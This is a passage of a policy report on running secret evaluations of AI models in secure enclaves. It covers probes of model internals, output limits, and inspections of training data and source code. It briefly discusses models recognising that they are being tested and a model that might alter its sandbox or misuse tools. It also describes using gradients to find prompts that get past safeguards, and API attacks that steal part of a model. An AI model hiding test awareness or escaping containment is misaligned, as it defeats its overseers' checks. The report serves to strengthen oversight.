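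The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. The rate of toxic replies was nearly the same, at 2.4% for the compressed model and 2.6% for the full one. Evaluators who test a compressed model should therefore check how compression affects the ability they want to measure.

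### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues openly list three compromises in the 2026 pilot.

Some of Google's inference code stayed hidden even though it had not passed the check on permitted operations. To avoid this, Google would have had to rebuild the model's software using only layers from open-source libraries, which the team judged too much work for the project. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it.

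Outsiders also could not reproduce every build of the enclave's operating system. The source code is public, but each build includes private signing keys, so someone who compiles the same code gets a different file. The team relied instead on published reference values and outside checks of the build process.

Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires evaluators to trust Google more.

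These compromises are more serious together than separately because Google was also the cloud company. The argument that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude assumes that the cloud company is neutral. In the pilot, Google was the host, even though it was not supposed to see the questions. It also supplied code that AVERI could not fully inspect, controlled the building and verified the attestation. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but these conditions do not support a claim that strong.

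There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as an engineer adding logged questions to a training set. It was weaker against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 trial was better designed in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, where neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the machines. A government evaluator could insist on a neutral host and run its own attestation service.

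An outside team should also attack the system before a government relies on it for classified questions. The technical report's 30 authors all worked for participating organisations, and half listed Google as an affiliation. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined, which develops PySyft.

### Why agreement takes longer than computing

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now the human work of making legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than the computing an enclave requires. The 2024 timings support this, since computing and file transfers took only about 4% of the process. But that trial used a tiny model and five rows of data, and the 28 minutes excluded any earlier legal negotiations. The technical report on the 2026 pilot gives no timings. In an evaluation with thousands of long tasks, computing could easily take longer than the review.

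Governments could shorten the review by reusing the same software. If several developers approved one standard program for asking questions and collecting replies, reviewers would only need to examine any changes to it before each new test. The evaluator could replace the questions without having the code approved again.

Technical protection may also reduce the legal work. In 2023 the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers use OpenMined's software to study its recommendation system without seeing the underlying data. Beers and Toner report that this made an extensive legal review unnecessary. But a leading model's weights are worth much more than Dailymotion's viewing records, so an AI developer's lawyers would probably be more cautious.

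### Far larger models

The 2026 pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such GPUs. Nobody has yet run a double-blind evaluation in an enclave that covers several servers and the connections between them.

GPUs that share a model constantly exchange data. Even if those connections are encrypted, the timing of the exchanges could reveal something about the model's design, as Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial. The developer would have to worry about this if the evaluator or a cloud company could watch the network.

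Specialised code could be an even bigger obstacle. Google decided that converting a small model's inference code was too much work for the pilot, and a leading model may depend on more custom software to run efficiently across many GPUs. For the largest models, a government evaluator may have to accept some code it cannot inspect, unless the developer prepares an inspectable version well in advance.

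### Tests of AI agents

In the pilot, the model received prompts and returned text. An agent also needs tools, which should run on a separate machine from the weights. Because hidden code cannot open a network connection, the developer and evaluator would have to approve a narrow channel between the model's enclave and a second enclave for the tools.

A double-blind test also makes it harder to supervise an agent. The developer knows its model best and might notice early signs of trouble, but it cannot see the tasks or what the model is doing, so the evaluator would have to watch the agent. Both sides should be able to stop the test, but under the pilot's procedure, only the side that launches the enclave can switch it off.

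Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain capable models, because if a model altered its weights, test software or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But their procedure hashes each piece of software as it loads, so catching a later change would require further checks during the test. An agent could also cause harm without changing any of this software, by using its permitted tools against the wrong target.

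### Developers that refuse

Every step of a double-blind evaluation depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer has to supply the weights, adapt its code and approve the evaluator's program. In the deployments that Beers and Toner studied, the company could reject any question the researchers proposed.

Beers and Toner argued in early 2025 that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. Their argument was premature, because the UK trial had protected only public material. The 2026 pilot makes it convincing for a small model and a set of written questions. A developer can still reasonably object that nobody has protected a leading model this way.

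Beers and Toner propose legislation as a backstop. They point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. A similar law for AI could let a neutral expert decide whether a test program was acceptable. The developer could object that the program would leak its secrets, but not that it might produce an embarrassing result. But a reluctant developer could still delay the test by adapting its code slowly, so the law would need deadlines.

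### Secret questions and valid tests

Keeping test questions secret prevents them from leaking into the models being tested. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found leaks inflate scores more in larger models. If the questions stay secret during a test, an evaluator can reuse them on the next model and compare the results fairly.

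A secret test can still be a bad one. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the test found no critical weakness. The benchmark leaves out some important hazards, and its results vary considerably with the choice of prompts. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts may not resemble what a patient criminal would type.

Keeping the questions secret does not stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. An enclave hides the questions from the developer's staff, but the model still has to process them, and prompts written to be clear-cut could make the test easier to detect.

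Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test. If AVERI had published a score, they could not have checked whether its questions were reasonable or whether its staff had judged the replies consistently. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, or that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' material. For a government test, a few outside experts with security clearance could review the questions and re-mark a sample of the replies without knowing the original marks.

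The evaluator must also decide what to tell the developer afterwards. A developer that learns only its overall score will not know what to fix, but one that receives the failed prompts could train its next model on them. The evaluator could describe each type of failure and release a few examples, then retire those examples and keep the rest secret for a second test. If the new model does well on the released examples but still fails the secret ones, the developer has probably fixed the examples without fixing the underlying problem.

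## Measuring a model's internals without releasing its weights

In the 2026 pilot, AVERI saw only the model's written replies. To find out whether a model has a hidden capability or recognizes a test without saying so, an evaluator may also need to measure what happens inside it. An enclave that holds the weights can run these measurements and release only the results. The developer then has to consider what someone could learn from them, since measurements of a model's internals can contain far more information than test scores.

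### An enclave, an interface and a controlled exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes an architecture with three parts. An enclave holds the weights and runs the model. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator measurements of the model's internals but not the weights. A "governed egress pipeline", or controlled exit for results, limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

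An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises tests could send in a set of prompts and ask for a score of how strongly the activations halfway through the model indicate test awareness. The interface would turn this request into commands for that model, and the sandbox would check the scores before releasing them. If several developers supported the same interface, the evaluator could reuse the test without learning how each developer's code is written.

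The paper also describes three topologies, or ways to deploy these parts, that distribute trust differently so that as many developers as possible will take part. Each part gives its operator a different way to cheat. The enclave's host can attack the hardware, the interface's supplier could make it return false measurements, and the exit's operator could withhold unfavorable results. If a developer insists on hosting the enclave to guard against theft, the evaluator could reasonably ask to rebuild the interface software and have a neutral party run the exit.

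According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production. That seems optimistic for models that need several servers and for any enclave whose host might attack the hardware. The interface is still only a concrete design, which engineers have to build and test. The paper suggests starting with a small pilot facility.

The think tank Pour Demain has proposed a similar architecture, which McCann-Sayles and Verma describe. A European pilot may follow. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event in Brussels on 16 November, lists a proposal for one and names two EU AI Office specialists as panellists, though their participation does not commit the office to a pilot.

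### What the four operations reveal

Pour Demain's design offers four operations: recording activations, steering, input gradients and expert-routing analysis. Each can help answer safety questions but can also expose part of the model's design.

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. Recording activations means copying these vectors while the model runs. An evaluator can then train a probe on them, for example to detect deception.

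A probe can appear to work when it has only memorised its training examples. *RouteVerify* (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations reveal if a step in its reasoning is correct. It never used examples from the same problem for both training and testing a probe, so the probe could not score well by recognising a problem it had already seen. A government evaluator needs to take the same precaution, so it needs enough varied examples inside the sandbox.

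Raw activations immediately expose a model's design, because the length of an activation vector is the width of the model's layers and the number of layers available for recording shows its depth.

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, to find out whether a pattern in them causes a behaviour. The evaluator runs two sets of prompts, one with a concept and one without it, and calculates the difference between their activations. Adding this difference to the activations in a new run strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept. *RouteVerify* used a related method that replaces activations with recorded ones, and compared four places to do this: the last token of a reasoning step, the last eight tokens, eight tokens around the point where two versions of the text diverge, and the whole step. An evaluator who changed only the last token might wrongly conclude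 that a pattern had no effect.

If only the model's replies leave the sandbox, steering reveals little about the model's design. The evaluator has to specify where in the model to steer, but the interface could accept "halfway through the model" instead of a layer number. The replies may be a bigger problem, because steering can make a model less likely to refuse and so lead it to produce hazardous text.

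Input gradients show which parts of a prompt most affect the output. If a model approves a dangerous command, the gradients may point to an odd phrase in the prompt that influenced the decision. An evaluator can also use gradients to find prompts that get past the model's safeguards. Those prompts may work on the commercial product too, so the developer will want to fix the weakness before anyone publishes them. A full gradient contains as many numbers for each token as the token's vector does, so it also reveals the model's width. A single influence score for each word would reveal much less and often be enough.

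Expert routing exists only in "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small networks called experts and use a few of them for each token. GLM-5.1 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights at a time, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *GLM-5.1*. A router gives each expert a score and sends the token to the experts it selects. Routing analysis records these scores and selections, or changes them to see the effect.

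Routing records can help check whether a restriction worked. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a system that puts some abilities in a separate group of private experts, which only authorised users can reach. To audit it, the researchers checked every choice of expert in the layers concerned. They stress that a clean record cannot make up for a failed test of whether the private experts are useful. For a safety evaluator, a clean record shows only that the model did not use the private experts. The other experts might have the same dangerous knowledge, so the evaluator would still have to test what the model can do without the private ones.

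Changing the router's scores affects the output only indirectly, by altering which experts the model uses and how much weight each receives. *RouteVerify* therefore compared this method with directly replacing the experts' combined output. Routing records reveal how many experts the model has, how many it uses for each token, and how evenly it divides the work, all of which would be useful to a competitor designing a similar model.

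### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain has tested recording activations in an enclave at close to the scale of a leading model. It ran GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, using enclave services from Tinfoil and the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool vllm-lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode added 33% to 38% to the running time when recording activations, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary inference.

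Vllm-lens attaches a short piece of code, called a hook, to each layer to copy out the activations as the layer runs. The hooks do not run when the GPU replays a recorded sequence of commands, so vllm-lens turns off this speed-up in the serving software. Without replay, every command incurs the encryption delay.

| Setup | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
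|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving, with the speed-up | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Speed-up off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% | Not given |
| Speed-up off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds appear to come from a different model, since the increases for GLM-5.1 are smaller. If so, the figure for GLM-5.1 is 33%, and 38% is for the other model. The middle row shows that turning off the speed-up causes nearly all of the extra time, while the hooks add a few percentage points at most.

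The percentages compare an enclave with the same slow setup outside an enclave, so they understate how long an evaluator would wait. Turning off the speed-up made the other model about 3.5 times slower even without confidential mode, and going from normal serving to vllm-lens in an enclave made it almost five times slower. At that rate, a test that normally takes four days would take nearly 20, about the whole period that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

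An evaluator can limit the delay by using the hooks only for tests that need them. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest changing vllm-lens so that only the layers under study run the slow way, but nobody has done this yet.

The test is better evidence about speed than about security, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and Pour Demain had no secret weights to protect. Pour Demain also probably used a compressed version of the model. At two bytes per weight, the model would fill about 1.5 terabytes, more than eight H200s can hold, and vLLM's guide describes running it at that size on 16 GPUs in two servers. Probes trained on a compressed model may not work as well on the full one. Pour Demain also demonstrated software for controlling access and results, but a real trial of those controls would need a developer with secrets to protect.

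### What a limit on size can stop

The simplest egress control is a limit on how much data can leave the sandbox each day. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the sandbox releases at most 50 megabytes a day, copying all the weights would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years, by which time the model would be worthless.

The same limit looks much less strict when applied to other kinds of results.

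| What leaves the sandbox | Size of each item | How much 50 megabytes can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 byte | 0.005% of the model |
| Activation vectors of 8,192 two-byte numbers | 16,384 bytes | About 3,000 vectors |
| Written replies | About 4 bytes per token | About 12 million tokens |
| Probe scores | 2 bytes | 25 million scores |

The limit works against any method of reconstructing the exact weights, including calculating them from activations, because 50 megabytes of information cannot determine a terabyte of unknown numbers. A thief might still target one valuable part of the model, so the developer should also set a limit for the whole evaluation.

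The limit would inconvenience honest evaluators who wanted to take activations out of the enclave. Recording every layer of an 80-layer model for a single 500-token prompt produces 40,000 vectors, which would take 13 days to release. It is far better to analyse them inside the enclave and release the results, since one probe score for each token of that prompt takes up only a kilobyte.

Distillation is harder to stop because it requires only examples of the model's behaviour, not the exact weights. An evaluator limited to 50 megabytes a day could take out about 250 million tokens of replies in 20 days. That might well be enough to teach a smaller model a valuable skill, especially if the evaluator chose the prompts for that purpose, though it would not transfer everything a leading model knows. Cutting the limit to one megabyte a day would still allow five million tokens over the same period.

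Vectors alone can also be enough to copy a useful ability from a model. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) tested this on commercial embedding models, which turn text into vectors so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. The researchers sent text to services from OpenAI and Cohere and trained their own models on the returned vectors. These "thief" models imitated the originals accurately and cheaply, and the researchers also explored combining both companies' models into one. An embedding model does a much narrower job than a chatbot, so this does not mean that a few thousand activation vectors would be enough to copy a leading model.

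Details of a model's design take up the least space. The width of its layers fits in two bytes, and a description of its whole architecture might fit on a page. Any limit on output size strict enough to block these details would also block all useful results.

### Recovering part of a model from its outputs

Even ordinary outputs can reveal parts of a model that its developer never meant to share. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, by querying the company's public API for less than $20. It also confirmed the models' widths for the first time, at 1,024 and 2,048. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the paper reported the exact width and estimated that recovering the whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

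OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed that the width was correct. The researchers agreed not to publish the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo and destroyed the data from that attack. Before the paper came out, they warned the companies they knew to be vulnerable, and Google and OpenAI changed their services.

The attack relied on two API features, one that reported the probabilities of possible next tokens and one that let customers adjust how likely the model was to choose particular tokens. Google and OpenAI responded by limiting the use of both in the same query, according to a post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Companies that had never offered the second feature, including Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

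Sandbox designers should therefore consider what an evaluator could learn by combining permitted operations, as well as the risk from each one. A developer might approve access to word probabilities one week and steering the next without noticing that the two together reveal something neither reveals alone.

Carlini and colleagues thought their method probably could not recover an entire model, because the earlier layers perform more complicated calculations that hide each layer from someone who sees only the final output. Evaluators who could export raw activations from every layer would not face that obstacle, because they could study one layer at a time. The size limit would still prevent them from recovering most of a very large model, but developers have good reason to keep raw activations inside the sandbox.

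Limiting the size of the results therefore stops someone from copying the weights but does not prevent distillation or keep the design secret. Trask and colleagues plan to develop software that masks a model's architecture during an evaluation. Until it exists, the developer has to rely on checks of what the results contain, and each of these checks can also remove evidence of danger.

### Reducing results to summaries

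Aggregation, which means releasing a summary such as an average, a count or a short description instead of the raw data, is usually the best way to protect a model's internals. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) reports an experiment with descriptions of activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The auditor received labels for the strongest features, including some labels that people had corrected, and did not have to interpret the activations directly.

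Averages can hide rare events, and the most dangerous behaviour may be rare. Suppose a probe for a hidden backdoor scores 0.01 on normal prompts and 0.9 on prompts that trigger the backdoor. If three of 10,000 prompts trigger it, the average score rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0103, which an evaluator could easily miss. The evaluator should also ask for the highest score and the number of prompts above a threshold. Both fit in a few bytes and reveal almost nothing about the model's design.

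Labels can also mislead because a convincing description may have little to do with what the model is doing. To check for this, the study of evidence packages gave the auditor a normal-looking package from a different case. If an auditor reaches the same conclusions with the wrong package, those conclusions did not depend on the correct one. A government evaluator could run this check on its own staff before relying on summaries from a developer's model.

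Software can enforce an agreed list of summaries. Google describes a filter that controls which monitoring data leaves its enclaves. Operators declare the names of the measurements in advance and tightly limit the values attached to them, and the filter deletes everything else. Programs inside the enclave can't create new measurements. These limits leave malicious code with few places to hide stolen data.

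In a safety test, an equally strict filter could remove the most important finding because nobody had expected it. For example, a filter that allowed only scores for deception and test awareness would have discarded the descriptions of activations that helped to explain Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. The evaluator needs a way to request a new measurement during the test and get a quick decision from someone other than the developer.

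### Adding noise

The exit can also add small random numbers, or noise, to results so that nobody can use exact values to work out the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* covers this method along with query limits and slower connections. Noise should be combined with a query limit because an evaluator can reduce it by repeating a query and averaging the results. Averaging 100 results reduces the noise by a factor of ten. The exit could instead return the same noisy result each time a query is repeated, although an evaluator might get round this by rephrasing the query.

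Adding noise to a count matters little when the effect is large. If a model behaves deceptively in 1,350 of 2,700 conversations, shifting the count by ten does not change the conclusion. But when Anthropic checked real coding sessions, it found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. With the same noise, an evaluator could not have distinguished seven from zero. Adding noise is therefore a poor choice for counts of rare, severe behaviour. The exit could give exact counts for agreed safety questions and add noise only to detailed measurements that might help someone reconstruct the model.

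### Approving each query

In the 2024 trial that Beers and Toner studied, Anthropic could deny any computation. A developer with that power can reject queries that seem designed to extract the model's architecture, but it can also reject queries that seem likely to find a fault.

The veto hinders tests of internals more than it hinders a fixed set of questions. Researchers who study activations rarely know all their queries in advance. They see an odd pattern, try steering it, and choose the next experiment based on the result. If each approval takes a day, an evaluator with 20 days gets only about 20 steps. The developer also learns from each request what the evaluator suspects, which could defeat the purpose of keeping the test secret.

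The two sides could approve types of query instead. For example, the agreement might allow any probe at any depth, provided that only one score per prompt leaves the enclave. The developer would not need to see the prompts or know what the probe was designed to detect. If the developer refuses a query outside these limits, it should have to justify the refusal to the neutral expert who settles other disputes. The evaluator's report should list the refused queries so that readers don't assume those tests ran and found nothing.

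### Having someone check the results before release

A reviewer can check a two-page summary for trade secrets but can't usefully check 3,000 vectors of 8,192 numbers each, or tell whether some of them are disguised weights. It makes more sense to review the code that produces numerical results and save the reviewer's time for text.

An official reviewing alone might not recognise that a harmless-looking detail reveals how the model works. But if both sides must approve every release, a developer's employee can block an embarrassing result by calling it a secret. The developer's reviewer should therefore be able to delay a finding only briefly, until the evaluator rewrites it or the neutral expert rules on it.

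*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a 2026 proposal, would give part of this work to an open AI model that both sides can inspect. The model would run inside an enclave, read the confidential material and report only on an agreed subject. The proposed uses are safety monitoring with a verifiably limited scope and repeated outside checks of a developer's internal practices. The same method could let a reviewer model read thousands of replies or descriptions of activations that no outsider may see. But the reviewer model could make mistakes, and the model under test might write something that misleads it. The evaluator could measure the reviewer's reliability by planting known faults in the material and counting how many it reports.

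Evaluators can avoid losing some findings by examining the detailed results before anyone filters them. Apollo Research suggested early on that evaluators might work with a model's weights in a secure room like those governments use for classified material. A similar room could let a few vetted evaluators view activations, gradients and routing records on a screen but not take them away. They might then notice a pattern that no one had thought to include in the permitted measurements.

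They would also remember parts of the design, so the developer would need the same restrictions on their future work that apply to people who read training code. The full measurements should stay sealed at the site until the agreed deletion date, so that the neutral expert can compare them with the released summary if the evaluator says that the exit removed an important finding.

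## Examining training data and source code without copying them

Measuring a model's internals can show an evaluator what information the model contains, but often not where that information came from. The evaluator needs the training data to trace the source, and also needs the code to find out how the developer selected the data and built its safeguards.

A leading developer's training data can fill hundreds of terabytes, far more than people could read, so the evaluator has to send in programs to search it. People can read the important parts of the code.

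### What data and code can show

| Question | What to examine | A useful test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did hazardous material go into training? | The full dataset, and records of what the developer removed | Search for dangerous subjects by word and by meaning | Unusual spellings, code words and other languages |
| Did test questions leak into training? | Data from every stage, including fine-tuning | Search for long runs of words that also appear in the questions | Paraphrases and translations |
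| Did someone poison the data? | The dataset, with the source and date of each document | Search for odd phrases that recur with unusual replies | Planted text that looks ordinary |
| Do the safeguards work as described? | Filter code, settings and records of past runs | Feed the filter known bad examples and count how many get through | A filter that works but was switched off |

To search for test questions that leaked into the training data without revealing them, the evaluator can hash each run of, say, 13 words and compare the hashes with those of the training text. The developer could identify a question only if its data already contained the same words, in which case the question is no longer a fair test. But changing one word changes the hash of every run that includes it, so this method misses paraphrases.

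Testers need both code and records to check a safeguard. Suppose a developer says it removed papers on dangerous viruses before training. The code shows what the filter looks for, and a test with known papers shows how many it catches. Only the records of the original run can show whether the developer used the filter and with which settings.

### The EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration

In 2024 OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested whether an outsider could search a private training set without reading it. EleutherAI hosted the data and acted as the developer. The set held more than 200,000 documents from public collections of web pages and instructions, and from a private dataset supplied by the UK institute.

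The institute's dataset contained a lot of sensitive information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These three relatively harmless agents stood in for more dangerous pathogens.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* explains that the evaluator first received mock data. The evaluator wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it through PySyft. EleutherAI could approve the program or request changes. After running the program on the real data, EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

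The program used TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight if it appears often in one document and rarely in the others. In the table, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
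| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

"Subtilis" worked best, probably because it has few variants. The search missed 43% of the influenza documents, and about 90% of the documents it returned for RSV were irrelevant. Many of the missed documents concerned products and reagents.

EleutherAI wanted only to establish whether the data contained each agent, which does not require finding every document. A search with an independent 57% chance of finding each relevant document will almost always find at least one if there are ten, but will miss it 43% of the time if there is only one.

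Low precision is a bigger problem when the question is yes-or-no, because someone has to read the returned documents to judge whether they are dangerous. EleutherAI did this in the demonstration. A real developer would be judging its own data, so the evaluator should be able to read a sample of the matches on a screen at the site. EleutherAI also suggests that a developer might release a few documents to help the evaluator understand its results.

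The researchers could calculate recall only because they knew which documents were dangerous. Nobody would know this about a real dataset, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before submitting it. Another option could be to mix known documents into a copy of the developer's data and count how many the search finds.

The demonstration left two problems unsolved. EleutherAI could read the search terms, though a double-blind enclave could hide them. The evaluator also had to trust that its program had run on the promised data, and EleutherAI left proving this to future work.

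### The Dailymotion study

The same weakness affected OpenMined's earlier work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user. OpenMined did the work for the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, online services and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. Dailymotion took part in 2023, and Twitter and LinkedIn joined similar projects.

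Dailymotion uploaded a table showing each video's title, tags and how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it. The researchers practised on mock data, then submitted their code and an explanation of what they wanted to learn. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

This finding is only as reliable as the table, which Dailymotion prepared. If the company had left out some videos, the researchers' code would still have run normally and produced a reassuring result. There is no sign that Dailymotion did this. Beers and Toner say future versions could add protection against deleted records and substituted models.

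### The court inspection of OpenAI's training data

A lawsuit led to much larger inspections. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. The *Daily News* and other newspapers brought a similar case. OpenAI offered to let the newspapers inspect its training data in a controlled setting, which the judge called a "sandbox".

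The two sides negotiated for months before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the rules in October 2024 in its *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol*.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Place | A secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another site it chose, with a laptop connected to the computer that held the data |
| People | Each inspector signs a nondisclosure agreement, shows photo identification and signs a daily log, and OpenAI gets the names five business days ahead |
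| Hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, with reasonable efforts to let programs run around the clock |
| Software | Inspectors can request tools seven days ahead, and OpenAI cannot unreasonably refuse |
| Notes | Inspectors can record counts, file sizes and match scores on a separate computer, but cannot copy the data into their notes |
| Supervision | OpenAI can watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying |
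| Extracts | OpenAI has seven business days to release a requested passage or object, and the court can settle the dispute |

A government evaluator could reuse much of this arrangement. If inspectors can take away counts in their notes and need approval only for passages of text, most of their work can continue without waiting for approval. Watching them from outside the room helps protect the developer's data without revealing everything they are looking for. OpenAI also had to provide an unmonitored room nearby where inspectors could talk and use the internet.

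Anthropic accepted similar terms in the *Bartz* case, agreeing to a secure room and an offline computer in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). But a court can also order a developer to hand over a copy. In another case against OpenAI, the company offered 20,000 words from a dataset called English Colang, but the court ordered it to produce the whole dataset under a sealed security protocol, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

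### Disruptions and lost work

In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November 2024, the newspapers said their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and were "nowhere near done". They had found millions of their articles. They also reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused or delayed some software and shut down searches.

In the same letter, OpenAI blamed badly constructed searches for overwhelming the system. It said it had organised hundreds of terabytes of data, built a powerful machine for the inspectors and installed hundreds of tools. It also said that some of the inspectors' requests were for software that was irrelevant or did not exist, and that the disruptions had stopped once the inspectors managed their use of the machine better.

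The two sides disagreed about who should search the data. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to say which of their works it had used. OpenAI objected that the newspapers had asked for separate answers about almost 20 million works, which amounted to nearly 500 million requests. It offered to run some of the more clearly defined searches itself.

On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) set aside for the inspection. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but the folder structure and file names were lost, so the newspapers could not use it to trace where their articles had gone. They had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, a TechCrunch article. OpenAI responded that the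 problem was caused by a change the newspapers had requested to the machine.

According to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the newspapers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. The training data was unaffected. But an evaluator with 20 days for a test could not recover from losing two weeks of work. The court's rules did not require backups. A government's agreement should let the evaluator keep an encrypted backup of its programs and results at the site and bar the developer from changing the machine without the evaluator's written consent.

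The newspapers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content while telling the court that it lacked efficient tools for searching its training data. They base this on an OpenAI witness's April 2026 testimony, most of which is blacked out in the public version.

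OpenAI accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whoever is right, an evaluator should ask at the start what search tools the developer has and what its own searches have found. A signed answer would make it harder for the developer to change its account later.

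The July filing also describes a dispute over a sample of ChatGPT conversations. The newspapers had asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. They allege that OpenAI then replaced about a tenth of the selected conversations because it had deleted some and failed to process others. This can bias a sample if the missing records differ from the rest. The evaluator can avoid this by having the developer freeze the records first and then choosing the sample at random.

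### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain has long experience of reviewing secret source code. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in November 2010 by arrangement with the UK government. The centre examined Huawei products used in British phone and broadband networks.

Huawei owned the centre, but British officials controlled much of its work. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), all staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically for six months. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020.

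The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The board insisted that the NCSC alone should decide which products the centre reviewed, but reported that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose in 2020.

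In 2019 the reviewers found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-network equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced a command that switched off other protections. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), they also found that Huawei's programmers were not following the company's own rules for writing secure code. The NCSC attributed the faults to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. An AI evaluator could use the same kind of review to check whether a developer follows its published safety procedures.

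The centre took much longer to show that the code it reviewed was the code in the product. It wanted to compile Huawei's source code into a binary (the file that a machine runs), compare that binary with the one used in British networks, and explain any differences. The board calls a successful match "binary equivalence".

| Year | Progress on matching code to products |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought |
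| 2016 | Huawei promised to supply the full code and the tools for building it |
| 2017 | Huawei appeared to begin supplying full code for UK products |
| 2018 | The centre had matched one product |
| 2019 | The centre had matched eight product builds |

The 2011 failure did not require dishonesty. Someone at headquarters had selected what seemed relevant, and the reviewers found that something was missing when they tried to build the product. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving an evaluator the main training code without the scripts that clean the data.

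In 2019 matching was still a special project for Britain and not a normal part of how Huawei built its software, so the NCSC doubted it would last. Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product, including five versions of its 5G base station software across four British operators, which multiplied the reviewers' work. AI developers also change their models and filters often, so an evaluator should record the exact version it reviewed and ask for a list of later changes.

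### Showing that the material is complete and was used

An evaluator needs to know that it has all the relevant material and that the developer used this material to make the model. Huawei's reviewers could check both things by building the product. The researchers who studied Dailymotion had no way to check either. The newspapers relied on OpenAI to find its own training data through a "reasonable search".

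The data may also be in more than one place. The court's second *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers data that Microsoft held for the later training of OpenAI's models. An evaluator that inspected only OpenAI's computers might have missed it. An evaluator should therefore ask for a list of every company that supplied, cleaned or stored data for the model, including contractors that hire people to write or rate answers.

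Some inexpensive checks can reveal gaps:

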